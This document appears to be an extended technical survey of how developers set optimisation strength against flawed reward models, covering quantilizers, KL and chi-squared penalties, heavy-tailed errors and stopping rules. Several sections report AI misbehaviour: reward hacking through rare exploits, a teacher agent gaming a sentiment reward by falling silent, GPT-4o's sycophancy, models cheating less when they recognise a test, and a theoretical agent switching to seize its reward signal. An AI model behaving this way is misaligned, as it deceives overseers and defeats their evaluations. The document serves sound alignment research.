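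All of this requires true-reward labels, and large values of N require many, because the estimate for best-of-100, for example, depends mostly on the few highest-ranked replies in the sample. A set of 200 labelled reference replies is worth only about four labels on best-of-100's own output (200 divided by the mean square multiplier, which is about 50) and about 38 labels on best-of-10's.

### Stopping when an evaluation score falls

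A developer who uses reinforcement learning can evaluate the model at intervals and stop training when its quality drops. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for cloud platforms where many customers train models on shared processors. Its rule ends a run after the model's evaluation score falls twice in a row and keeps the best saved version.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule only on simulated jobs. In the main test, 80% of the jobs were reinforcement learning from human feedback. They programmed 60% of those to overoptimise, with evaluation scores that peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through. In the table, precision is the share of stopped runs that were overoptimising, and recall is the share of overoptimising runs that the rule stopped.

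| Rule | Precision | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every reinforcement learning run at 65% of its length | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| EvalStop | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| EvalStop with the noisiest evaluations | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

The false-alarm rates are probably too low. A rule that stops every reinforcement learning run stops all the healthy ones, so its rate should be 100%. The reported 64.5% makes sense only if the total includes other kinds of job. Among healthy reinforcement learning runs alone, EvalStop's rate would be about 2.3%.

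Training loss did poorly because of how the simulation was designed. Zhang and colleagues made the loss level off at about the same point whether or not a run was overoptimising, so no rule based on it could have told the two kinds of run apart. They say the main validation still missing is a replay of real training records.

In the simulations, stopping a run after two consecutive falls saved 24% of the planned computing time when evaluations took place after every 5% of the run. Evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%, because the second fall came too late. A rule requiring four consecutive falls almost never stopped a run.

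The simulated evaluations also had only random errors, independent from one check to the next. If an evaluation consistently rewarded confident false promises, its score would keep rising as the assistant got worse, and EvalStop would not stop the run.

### How precisely can a sample measure r?

Liu and colleagues say there is currently no principled method for choosing the best r, the correlation that their max-min training needs. A labelled sample at least gives a range. Suppose reviewers rate 200 staff replies and the correlation between their ratings and the proxy scores is 0.4. The statistician Ronald Fisher showed that the quantity

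z = ½·log((1 + r)/(1 − r))

is roughly normally distributed, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n samples. Here z is 0.424 and its standard error is 0.071, so a 95% interval for z runs from 0.284 to 0.563. Converting back gives an r between about 0.28 and 0.51.

The penalty weight √(1 − r²)/r is about 3.5 at the lower end of the range for r and 1.7 at the upper end. With 2,000 labels and the same measured correlation, the weight would be between 2.1 and 2.6.

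The twofold range in the penalty does not change the choice of N in the running example. Best-of-2 has the best guarantee for every r up to about 0.61, which covers the whole interval. The company should check whether its choice changes across the interval before paying for more labels.

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward. If the company weights actions by how often staff take them, the interval for r corresponds to angles between 59° and 74°. But the stopping rule weights all possible actions equally, so estimating its θ would require labels on uniformly sampled actions. Collecting those labels is feasible for a small grid world but not for text.

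Fisher's method assumes that scores and ratings roughly follow a joint normal distribution, and rare disasters break this assumption badly. Suppose true value equals the score except for the top-scoring reply in every 10,000, which does 500 points of harm. The real correlation between score and value is about 0.49. A sample of 200 replies has a 98% chance of including no such reply, and if it includes none, the measured correlation is exactly 1.

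### Which errors are worth fearing?

The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed a way for policymakers who distrust their model of the economy to decide how much model error to guard against. An imagined opponent replaces that model with a less favorable one but incurs a penalty for each nat of KL divergence between the two. A smaller penalty lets the opponent choose a more extreme model, which makes the policymaker more cautious.

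Hansen and Sargent set the price by asking how easily the available data could tell the feared model from the assumed one:

1. Pick a price and work out which model the opponent would choose.
2. Simulate many data sets as large as the real one, half from each model.
3. For each data set, pick the model that makes it more probable, and count the mistakes.
4. Adjust the price until the error rate is acceptable, typically around 10% to 20%.

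An error rate of 50% means the data cannot distinguish the two models at all. A rate near zero means the real data would almost certainly have exposed the feared model, so there is little reason to guard against it.

Suppose the company has 200 reviewed replies and believes that one staff reply in 100 contains a false promise that loses 5 points, so k = 0.05. To raise the average loss, the opponent's best choice is to multiply the odds of a false promise by exp(5/price).

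| Price per nat | Feared share of false promises | Error rate with 200 replies | Feared k | Best q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 2% | 28% | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 4.5 | 3% | 14% | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 3.0 | 5% | 4% | 0.25 | 0.22 |

With a penalty of 4.5 points, the company guards against three false promises in 100 and sets q = 0.17. With 2,000 reviewed replies and the same error rate, it guards against about 1.5 in 100 and lowers q to 0.12. The company becomes gradually less cautious as it gathers more evidence.

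The test also keeps the company worried about rare disasters when it should be. If one reply in a million causes a 500-point harm under the assumed model, and one in 10,000 does under the feared model, a test on 200 replies would pick the wrong model 49% of the time. Finding no such harm in 200 replies therefore gives the company almost no reason to stop fearing the second model.

Hansen and Sargent's penalty limits changes to a model, while the coefficient β limits changes to the policy. Their standard still raises a problem for β. In the game that Brekelmans and colleagues use to justify a KL penalty, the adversary's most damaging choice is a reward function that gives every reply the same value, whatever β is. If the company's labels show a clear correlation between score and true value, they rule out that reward function. By Hansen and Sargent's standard, the KL penalty then guards against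 an error that the company already has good evidence against.

### Behaviour that the sample leaves out

Labels on the reference policy's replies provide no evidence about replies that policy never produces. Even detecting such behaviour is difficult. Liu and colleagues used a network to compare policies in the pandemic and glucose simulators. It detected no behaviour that the reference policy never produces, but they warn that it may have missed rare events.

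Reviewing the optimised system's own drafts is a better test, because it covers whatever new behaviour optimisation has produced. But it still covers only the questions in the test, and customers may ask different ones after launch. For an agent that works through long tasks, harm may also build up over many steps that each look acceptable to a reviewer.

### When the check becomes a second proxy

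Once a developer uses a check to choose a setting, the check becomes a target of optimisation. Part of the problem is the bias that Smith and Winkler described. Suppose ten settings are equally good and reviewers rate 200 drafts from each, with a standard deviation of 2 points per rating. The setting with the highest average will look about 0.22 points better than it is. Collecting a fresh set of reviews for the chosen setting removes this bias.

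Fresh reviews do not help if the reviewers share the proxy's mistakes. If confident false promises impress them too, the company will choose the setting that produces more of those promises. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting true-reward labels from another language model acting as a judge, or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. HedgeTune would then find the setting whose answers that model scores highest, which is not necessarily the best setting.

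Choosing among ten settings puts far less optimization pressure on a check than training against it. A mediocre check may therefore be good enough to choose N even if it would be a terrible training target. This advantage shrinks if the developer tries hundreds of variants or reuses the check across many releases.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update had passed most of its checks, but it made the model too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

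The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and the other changes had each looked beneficial by themselves, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone, and launched it because of the positive signals from users.

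The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company now says the launch was the wrong call. It has committed to blocking launches when proxy measurements or qualitative signals point to behaviour problems, even if user trials look good.

The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used to train the update. If people approve of flattery, it will score well in both the reward and the trial. The testers were useful because their judgement did not come from those ratings.

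One case cannot show how often testers' doubts are right, since harmless updates may also feel slightly off to somebody. But a developer can treat disagreement between independent checks as evidence that the proxy's error is larger than it seemed. A developer following the worst-case rule would keep the testers' explanation in the uncertainty set until evidence ruled it out, while one who maximises expected value would give it more probability. Both would have had a reason to optimise less, or at least to test for what the testers had noticed.

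### Models that notice tests

A test measures the error in deployment only if the system behaves the same way in the test as in deployment. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety evaluations than in comparable real use, so the evaluations overestimated how badly these models would behave in deployment.

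Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to the results, but telling it what the evaluation was testing changed them substantially. A correct description improved the results, and a wrong one made them worse. The gap between testing and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

A small experiment suggests that tests before deployment may understate how often a model will cheat once deployed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%.

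The two results may be compatible, because that line also contains a hint about what the benchmark measures. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment.

In Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on behaviour. Without such an estimate, a developer cannot correct the test results for that effect.

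Suppose the company's drafting model makes false promises a fifth as often when it recognises a review, roughly the change in the Fable 5.2 experiment. The company would estimate k as 0.01 instead of 0.05 and set q = 0.045, which guarantees 8.66 instead of the 9.0 possible with the correct estimate. That loss is modest, but if the model made no false promises during reviews, the company would estimate k as 0 and optimise fully.

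The company can reduce the difference by generating drafts for real customer questions and reviewing them without sending them. It can also keep monitoring the assistant after launch, but this is getting harder too. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

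## Is the reference policy a safe place to stay near?

A conservatism setting keeps a system near its reference policy. How much protection this gives depends on what the reference policy does and how the developer measures distance from it.

A limit on KL divergence, the most common measure, only weakly restricts rare events. Suppose the reference policy exploits a flaw in the reward model once in a million replies. A policy that otherwise behaves the same could exploit it in about 20% of replies and stay within a KL limit of 2.3 nats. The quantilizer with the same divergence, q = 0.1, could exploit it at most once in 100,000 replies. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which studies training against automatic checkers, notes that a KL limit implies a small probability of hacking when both the limit and the reference policy's probability of hacking are small. Even a limit of 0.1 nats would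 allow the one-in-a-million exploit in about 1.2% of replies.

### Huge errors at almost no KL cost

How much a policy gains from such rare exploits depends on how large the proxy's errors can get. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as true value plus an error and ask what happens if the error is heavy-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

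"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any average reward, however high, and any KL divergence, however small, some policy achieves both. Such a policy can be constructed by choosing a high threshold t and raising the probability of scoring above t to c/t, where c is the desired gain in average reward. Replies above the threshold score more than t, so the average rises by at least about c. As t grows, the policy changes a smaller share of its replies, and the KL divergence shrinks to zero.

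Suppose the chance of an error above x points is 1/x³ for any x of at least 1. Both policies in the table raise the average score by about 15 points.

| Error the policy seeks | Reference probability | New probability | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

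The second policy copies the reference policy in 99,999 replies out of 100,000, so its average true value hardly changes unless true value is heavy-tailed too. If the error's tail were exponential with an average of 1, the same gain would require at least 12.2 nats.

The theorem covers language models because they produce text by adding one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. A policy can therefore produce any probability distribution over the finished texts.

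Heavy tails remove the KL penalty's worst-case guarantee, which requires a finite average of exp(hidden cost/β). They also undermine the Bayesian reading of the penalty, because multiplying the reference policy by exp(score/β) gives weights that cannot be scaled to add up to one. A satisficer that picks at random among replies above a score threshold does no better. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average true value back to that of the reference policy.

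That outcome wastes the optimisation but does no harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the error's tail determines whether over-optimisation is merely useless for the true goal or damages it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the usual assumption that errors are independent of true value. In their example, large errors tend to occur where true value is low, so selecting for high scores drives true value to its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the score threshold cuts true value to about a quarter if the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², and to about a sixteenth if it falls as 1/x⁴. The relationship between errors and true value can therefore matter as much as the size of the errors.

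### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, and so were the Pythia model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 random sequences were ambiguous.

Random samples reveal little about the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with very high rewards. The best one they found was so improbable under the reference policy that using it in 1% of replies would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from that policy and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it cannot rule out a better exploit.

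A reward model can be unsafe even if its errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering β raises true value without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and if true value has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw true value fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value are not independent in practice, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked.

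In later experiments, Zhang, Li and colleagues created heavy tails on purpose (*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, 2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a small reward model and judged the results with a stronger one. They raised the size of each proxy score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, which keeps the ranking but exaggerates the extremes. At the 8th power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. The score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but it rose and levelled off with penalties based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes log(1 + chi-squared).

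The same pattern appeared in a more natural test, where a policy learned to write strings of tokens, often nonsense, that fooled an 8-billion-parameter reward model. But all the runs used β = 1, and these Rényi divergences are never smaller than the KL divergence, so a Rényi penalty at the same β is at least as strict. Part of the benefit may therefore come from extra caution rather than from a better measure of distance.

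### Chi-squared limits and capped rewards

The theoretical case for chi-squared is stronger. Both policies in the table have very large chi-squared divergences, and the one with the lower KL divergence has the higher chi-squared divergence. A chi-squared limit bounds the gain from errors as long as their variance is finite. For the errors in that example, a limit of 9 (the value for a 0.1-quantilizer) caps the gain at 2.6 points. Taylor's bound for quantilizers requires even weaker assumptions when errors are never negative, because it holds even if their variance is infinite.

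The developer could instead cap the reward. The customer-service assistant's scores stop at 10, so no policy can gain more than 5 points over the reference policy. A cap removes the incentive to look for ever larger errors, but it does not limit the harm that a reply scoring 10 might do.

Capping can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits are heavy-tailed. If the developer caps its rewards, a ruinous loss counts the same as a large one. A chi-squared limit is better for such a system. Capping suits a reward model whose very high scores mean little.

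### A model of a trusted person

Chi-squared penalties and quantilizers assume that the reference policy is safe. The company trusts its staff, but the assistant starts from a language model trained to imitate them, and the model may do things that staff never would.

Suppose staff never reveal another customer's address, but the model does so once in 1,000 replies, causing 50 points of harm each time. If the company estimated k from staff replies, it would get zero and optimise fully. But the model's k is 0.05, and even a 0.1-quantilizer could reveal an address once in 100 replies. The company therefore has to measure k on the model's own drafts.

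Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this gap will persist even for an ideal imitator. Training makes the imitator give a reasonable probability to whatever the person does, but doesn't make it rule out everything the person would refuse to do. So a policy and the person can both have a small KL divergence from the imitator while the policy's KL divergence from the person is infinite.

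Their main theorem concerns a Bayesian imitator, which weighs many hypotheses about how the person behaves and gives more prior weight to those that a shorter computer program can express. The argument runs as follows:

1. For each hypothesis about the person, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, then predicts that the person will pursue the agent's reward by any means.
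2. Writing the second hypothesis takes only some extra bits, to describe the event, the reward and a few other details. With Δ extra bits, it has at least 2^(−Δ) times the prior weight of the first.
3. Past data cannot change this ratio, because the two hypotheses have made identical predictions so far.
4. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue reward by any means, at a total KL cost of at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

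If Δ is 30, a lifetime limit of 21 nats would not prevent the switch, however long the agent continues afterwards. More training data hardly helps, because although it uses up the simplest new events, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. In Cohen and Hutter's earlier work, a Bayesian agent became cautious because it could not rule out that the world would turn disastrous after a new event. Here, similar uncertainty in the imitator lets the agent misbehave without exceeding the limit.

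The result is worrying if near-maximal reward requires something unacceptable, such as the agent seizing control of its own reward signal. It also depends on an idealised imitator that no computer can run.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and a separate model rewarded the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The reference policy was also Mixtral. The teacher had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, or less than 0.1 nats per token.

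With 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing back, and an empty reply received a neutral reward of 0.5. Most of that divergence came in the first few turns, because once the conversation had fallen silent, Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat teacher's in 88.7% of comparisons and above the 10-nat teacher's in 84.7%.

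A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the reference policy shows once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would feature a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the reference policy that models them.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can redirect an imitator towards simple, inhuman behaviour with only a small KL divergence. The theory also requires the highest-reward policies to be generally simple, which Cohen and colleagues say the experiment does not test. The results suggest that developers should limit total KL rather than KL per token. In longer conversations with the same total KL limit, the teacher with a 10-nat limit was silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the teacher with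 a 20-nat limit was silent more often.

### Asking for help when uncertain

Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator as the reference policy. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give an action probabilities of 5%, 2% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help.

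If the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any policy within a KL limit of the imitator is then within the same limit of the person. This applies a worst-case rule to the reference policy instead of the reward, and it restores the protection that the worst-case argument had lost. The imitator also asks for help only rarely as time goes on, because the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite.

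Nobody has a practical way to compute this imitator yet. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility. The company could use a simpler version now by passing a customer's question to staff whenever several models of staff behaviour predict different replies.

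### Small steps that multiply

Even if the reference policy imitates a person perfectly, limits on single steps can fail over a long task. If a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses each of ten steps separately, it can double the probability of each step, so a harmful ten-step sequence can become 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely. A plan that the person would carry out once in a million attempts could happen about once in 1,000.

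This matters only if the harm comes from the sequence as a whole. When the assistant answers ten unrelated customers, the total expected harm is at most 10k/q. But an agent that gradually gains a customer's trust and then misuses it might do nothing unusual at any single step.

The developer can avoid the multiplication by quantilizing whole plans. With q = 0.5, no plan becomes more than twice as likely, however many steps it has. Carey does this in the game experiments by treating complete policies as the actions.

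The table compares the options for a conversation of ten replies, assuming each reply's score is evenly spread from 0 to 10 and independent of the others.

| Method | Average score per reply | Largest multiplier on a whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Each reply, q = 0.1 | 9.5 | 10 billion |
| Each reply, q = 0.794 | 6.0 | 10 |
| Whole conversation, q = 0.1 | 6.6 | 10 |

For the same protection, quantilizing the whole conversation gives a better score than quantilizing each reply, but both lose most of what optimisation gained. Every rationale that relies on the k/q bound has this problem, including the regret and satisficing versions. Someone who maximises expected value can keep the higher score if harmful sequences seem unlikely enough, but has to estimate that probability.

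If the harm depends only on the agent's situation at each moment, the developer need only limit how much more often the agent enters each situation than the reference policy does. The guaranteed value is then the average proxy score minus k times the largest such increase. For a task with a finite number of situations, linear programming finds the best policy in a reasonable time. That policy can choose actions based only on the current situation (and, in some versions, the time elapsed), though it may have to choose at random. The chi-squared penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues apply to visited situations is a softer version of this limit. Both work only if the description of a situation includes whatever makes it harmful, such as what the agent has already told the customer.

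The protection from a KL penalty can also weaken over repeated rounds of training. Suppose a developer trains with the penalty, makes the result the new reference policy and repeats the process with the same score. If each round reaches its optimum, n rounds with coefficient β give the same policy as one round with β/n. Five rounds at β = 1.9 are therefore equivalent to one round at 0.38, and they make the best replies 26 times as likely, compared with 5.3 times after a single round at 1.9. DeepSeek's resets of its reference model loosen the penalty in this way. To keep the original protection, a developer has to measure distance from the original reference policy.

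### What the reference policy rarely does

Long tasks make coverage a serious problem. If staff get each of 50 steps right 90% of the time, they complete only about 0.5% of tasks without a mistake. A quantilizer over whole tasks with q = 0.1 can raise that to at most about 5%.

Huang and colleagues prove that poor coverage limits every method that relies on an imperfect reward model. For a policy the developer would like to match, they define a coverage coefficient C, the average over that policy's replies of

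the policy's probability of the reply / the reference policy's probability of the reply

If the developer wants one particular reply that the reference policy writes once in 100 attempts, C is 100. A large C means poor coverage. As before, ε² is the reward model's mean squared error. For any method and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a case in which the method falls short of a policy with coverage coefficient at most C by at least

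¼ · ε · √C

If the reference policy writes a reply once in C attempts, the reward model can be wrong about it by as much as ε√C without exceeding a mean squared error of ε². Neither the reward model nor more computing power can then show whether the reply is excellent or mediocre.

With ε = 0.1, the unavoidable shortfall is 0.25 points for a reply that staff write once in 100 attempts, and 2.5 points for one they write once in 10,000. Halving the shortfall requires halving the reward model's error or making the reply four times as common. InferenceTimePessimism comes within a constant factor of this limit, so a better sampling method could improve on it only a little in the worst case.

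Poor coverage hurts the regret rule most directly, because regret includes missed opportunities. It also hurts a satisficer whose aspiration is higher than the reference policy can support. Someone following the worst-case rule may never notice poor coverage, because the reference policy's value is guaranteed regardless of it.

Reducing the penalty is a poor remedy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) observes that training with a distance penalty gets close to the best true reward only if either the reference policy or the proxy is good enough, and that a weaker penalty lets the system exploit the proxy's mistakes. The developer can instead improve the reference policy by adding demonstrations of the behaviour it lacks, or collect labels on the rare replies that matter.

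Another approach builds the caution into the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar replies. Policies trained with a KL penalty did much better than those trained without one when the reward model was ordinary, but worse when it was pessimistic. Without the penalty, the system no longer has to stay close to the reference policy's behavior, but the developer relies entirely on the reward model's pessimism.

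### When the reference policy is itself dangerous

Starting from a more capable model is the obvious way to improve coverage, but such a model may already do dangerous things that staff would not or could not do, and staying close to it preserves that behavior. MIRI acknowledges that quantilization depends strongly on the choice of action distribution.

If the dangerous behaviour scores well, a quantilizer can also choose it more often than the reference policy does. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of attempts. If the shortcut always had the highest score, a quantilizer based on that model would take it every time for any q up to 0.34. A larger q, which optimises less, would allow some honest attempts, but even full imitation would take the shortcut 34% of the time.

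The running example shows how much extra danger better coverage is worth. Suppose the company replaces its staff-like reference policy with a stronger model whose scores are evenly spread from 5 to 10. High-scoring replies are now twice as common, and a q-quantilizer guarantees 10 − 2.5q − k/q, which is 10 − 2√(2.5k) at the best choice of q. The staff-like policy guaranteed 9.0 with k = 0.05. The stronger model guarantees more only if its k is below 0.1, so the company should switch only if the new model does less than twice as much hidden harm on average. That condition is hard to meet if the model can plan and carry out frauds the staff would never think of.

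The company could filter the reference policy before optimising, because a reply with zero probability under the reference policy stays impossible under a quantilizer or any finite KL or chi-squared limit. If a filter removed 99% of the hidden cost, k would fall from 0.05 to 0.0005, the best q would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, and the guarantee would rise from 9.0 to 9.9.

However, filtering barely changes k if the filter misses the same harm as the reward model, such as confident false promises. Reviewers are also most likely to miss the harmful replies that pass the filter, so the company may think k has fallen further than it has and choose too small a q.

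## How the choice should depend on stakes and deployment domain

In the running example, higher stakes justify more caution only if the possible harm grows faster than the benefit.

Under the worst-case rule, the assistant guarantees a true value of 10 − 5q − k/q, which is highest when q = √(k/5). With k = 0.05, the best q is 0.1. Suppose the company's customers are now large businesses, so a good reply is worth a hundred times as much and hidden harm is a hundred times as bad. Every term in the guarantee grows a hundredfold, so the best q is still 0.1.

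If only the hidden cost grows, the best settings become more cautious. Raising k from 0.05 to 0.2 doubles the best q from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers the guarantee from 9 to 8. The best N falls from 13 to 6, and the best KL coefficient rises from 0.71 to 1.4.

At k = 5, the best q is 1 and the guarantee is zero. When k is above 5, even the unoptimised assistant does more harm than good, so the company should not deploy it. This assumes that sending no reply is worth zero. If the company could instead send form letters worth 4 points each, the assistant's guarantee would have to be at least 4, which is possible only for k up to 1.8. The best q at k = 1.8 is 0.6, so the company should switch to form letters well before the best q reaches 1.

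The table shows what each rationale recommends when the hidden cost quadruples and the benefits stay the same.

| Rationale | Starting assumption | Best q at first | Best q after harm quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | k = 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Regret | k between 0 and 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Expected value | 4% chance that harm is concentrated | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Satisficing | Aspiration of 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

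Higher stakes do not change a satisficer's q, which depends only on the aspiration level. But the company can still tolerate an average hidden cost of only 0.2, so if each false promise does four times the harm, it can tolerate only a quarter as many. Higher stakes therefore mainly affect whether to deploy a satisficer at all.

### Features that should move the setting

Some deployments limit how much harm one action can do. For example, the company might let the assistant promise refunds only up to a small sum. Full optimisation can then be the safest choice, as in Carey's case of bounded losses. With k = 0.05, this holds up to 1 point of harm per reply under the worst-case rule, and up to 2 points for a satisficer with an aspiration of 8. If the harm is either evenly spread or concentrated in the highest-scoring replies, it holds up to 1.25 points under the regret rule, and up to 5 points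 for a company that maximises expected value and gives concentrated harm a 4% chance.

The change at these limits can be abrupt. If the worst reply does 0.8 points of harm, full optimisation guarantees 9.2 and the best quantilizer guarantees 9.0. If all harms quadruple, full optimisation guarantees 6.8 and the best quantilizer guarantees 8.0, so the worst-case choice switches from full optimisation to q = 0.2.

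The system can be less cautious when harm is reversible. If the company can undo three quarters of the harm, perhaps by correcting a false promise before the customer relies on it, k falls to a quarter of its original value. The best q then halves under every rationale except satisficing, under which the company can tolerate four times as many false promises.

How quickly the company notices errors matters most when it is unsure where the harm lies. Suppose again that k is 0.05 and the harm is either evenly spread or confined to the top-scoring 0.1% of replies. The company starts with some q and switches to q = 0.1 if it discovers the harm is concentrated. The table gives the best starting q.

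| When the company notices concentrated harm | Worst case | Regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| After 10% of all replies | 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| After 1% of all replies | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.002 |

Fast detection justifies a much bolder start under the regret and expected-value rules. It does not change the choice under the worst-case rule, because if the harm is concentrated, even a brief bold start loses something. If the company notices the harm after 1% of replies, starting at q = 0.02 lowers the guarantee only from 9.00 to 8.98. Even full optimisation would then average 8.51 over the whole period, which is enough for a satisficer with an aspiration of 8. Fast detection does not help if the first disaster is irreversible and ends the deployment, because the company cannot become more careful afterwards.

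Using the same setting millions of times multiplies benefits and harms alike, so it does not by itself change the best q. But it does make rare events likely. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance per reply has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a million replies.

Copying also makes errors happen together. Suppose the company optimises fully and would go out of business if its average true value fell below 5. With one reward model that has a 4% chance of being dangerously flawed, the company has a 4% chance of failing. If it divided the work among 100 such models with independent flaws, the chance would be about 0.7%. The expected value is 7.95 either way, so only a company that counts failure as an additional loss, or has an aspiration of 5, would have a reason to divide the work. Under the worst-case rule, dividing the work would make no difference, because all 100 models could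 be flawed.

A large deployment is a better reason to test than to raise q. Learning whether the harm is concentrated would raise the expected value by 0.16 points per reply. The test costs the same for a company that sends a thousand replies as for one that sends a million, but the first would gain 160 points and the second 160,000.

Finally, the company may not bear all the harm. If k is really 0.2 but customers bear three quarters of the harm, a company that counts only its own losses will act as if k were 0.05 and set q = 0.1. This guarantees 7.5 for everyone together, while q = 0.2 would guarantee 8.0. No rationale corrects this, because each one starts from the harms the company chooses to count.

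### Where a program checks the answers

When a program can compare an answer with the correct one, there is little room for hidden cost, so the formula for q supports hard optimisation. Developers mostly follow this approach. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a training report on a successor to DeepSeek-R1, says that different domains benefit from different strengths of KL penalty, and that a weak penalty or none at all could work better for mathematics. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the developers of the Mellum 2 model used reinforcement learning only on tasks that a program could check, which avoided a reward model whose noise could dominate training.

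*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) describes training a 106-billion-parameter model in stages. The table shows three of them.

| Stage | What judges the answers | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science and puzzles | Programs | 0 |
| Competitive programming | Software tests | 0, then 0.000001 |
| Web search | A language model | 0.001 |

Chang and colleagues trained against a learned reward model only in the last stage, because that kind of reward is the easiest to exploit. They argue that this order shortens the time the model spends optimising it. The order does prevent later training from building on any exploits the model has learned, but it does not by itself shorten the stage. They also acknowledge that some of their conclusions come from experience rather than full comparisons, so the recipe is better evidence of current practice than of the best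 coefficients.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) offers a reason for this pattern. It describes the KL penalty as a last-resort hedge that limits the damage from a flawed proxy without fixing the proxy. A developer with an accurate checker needs this hedge less.

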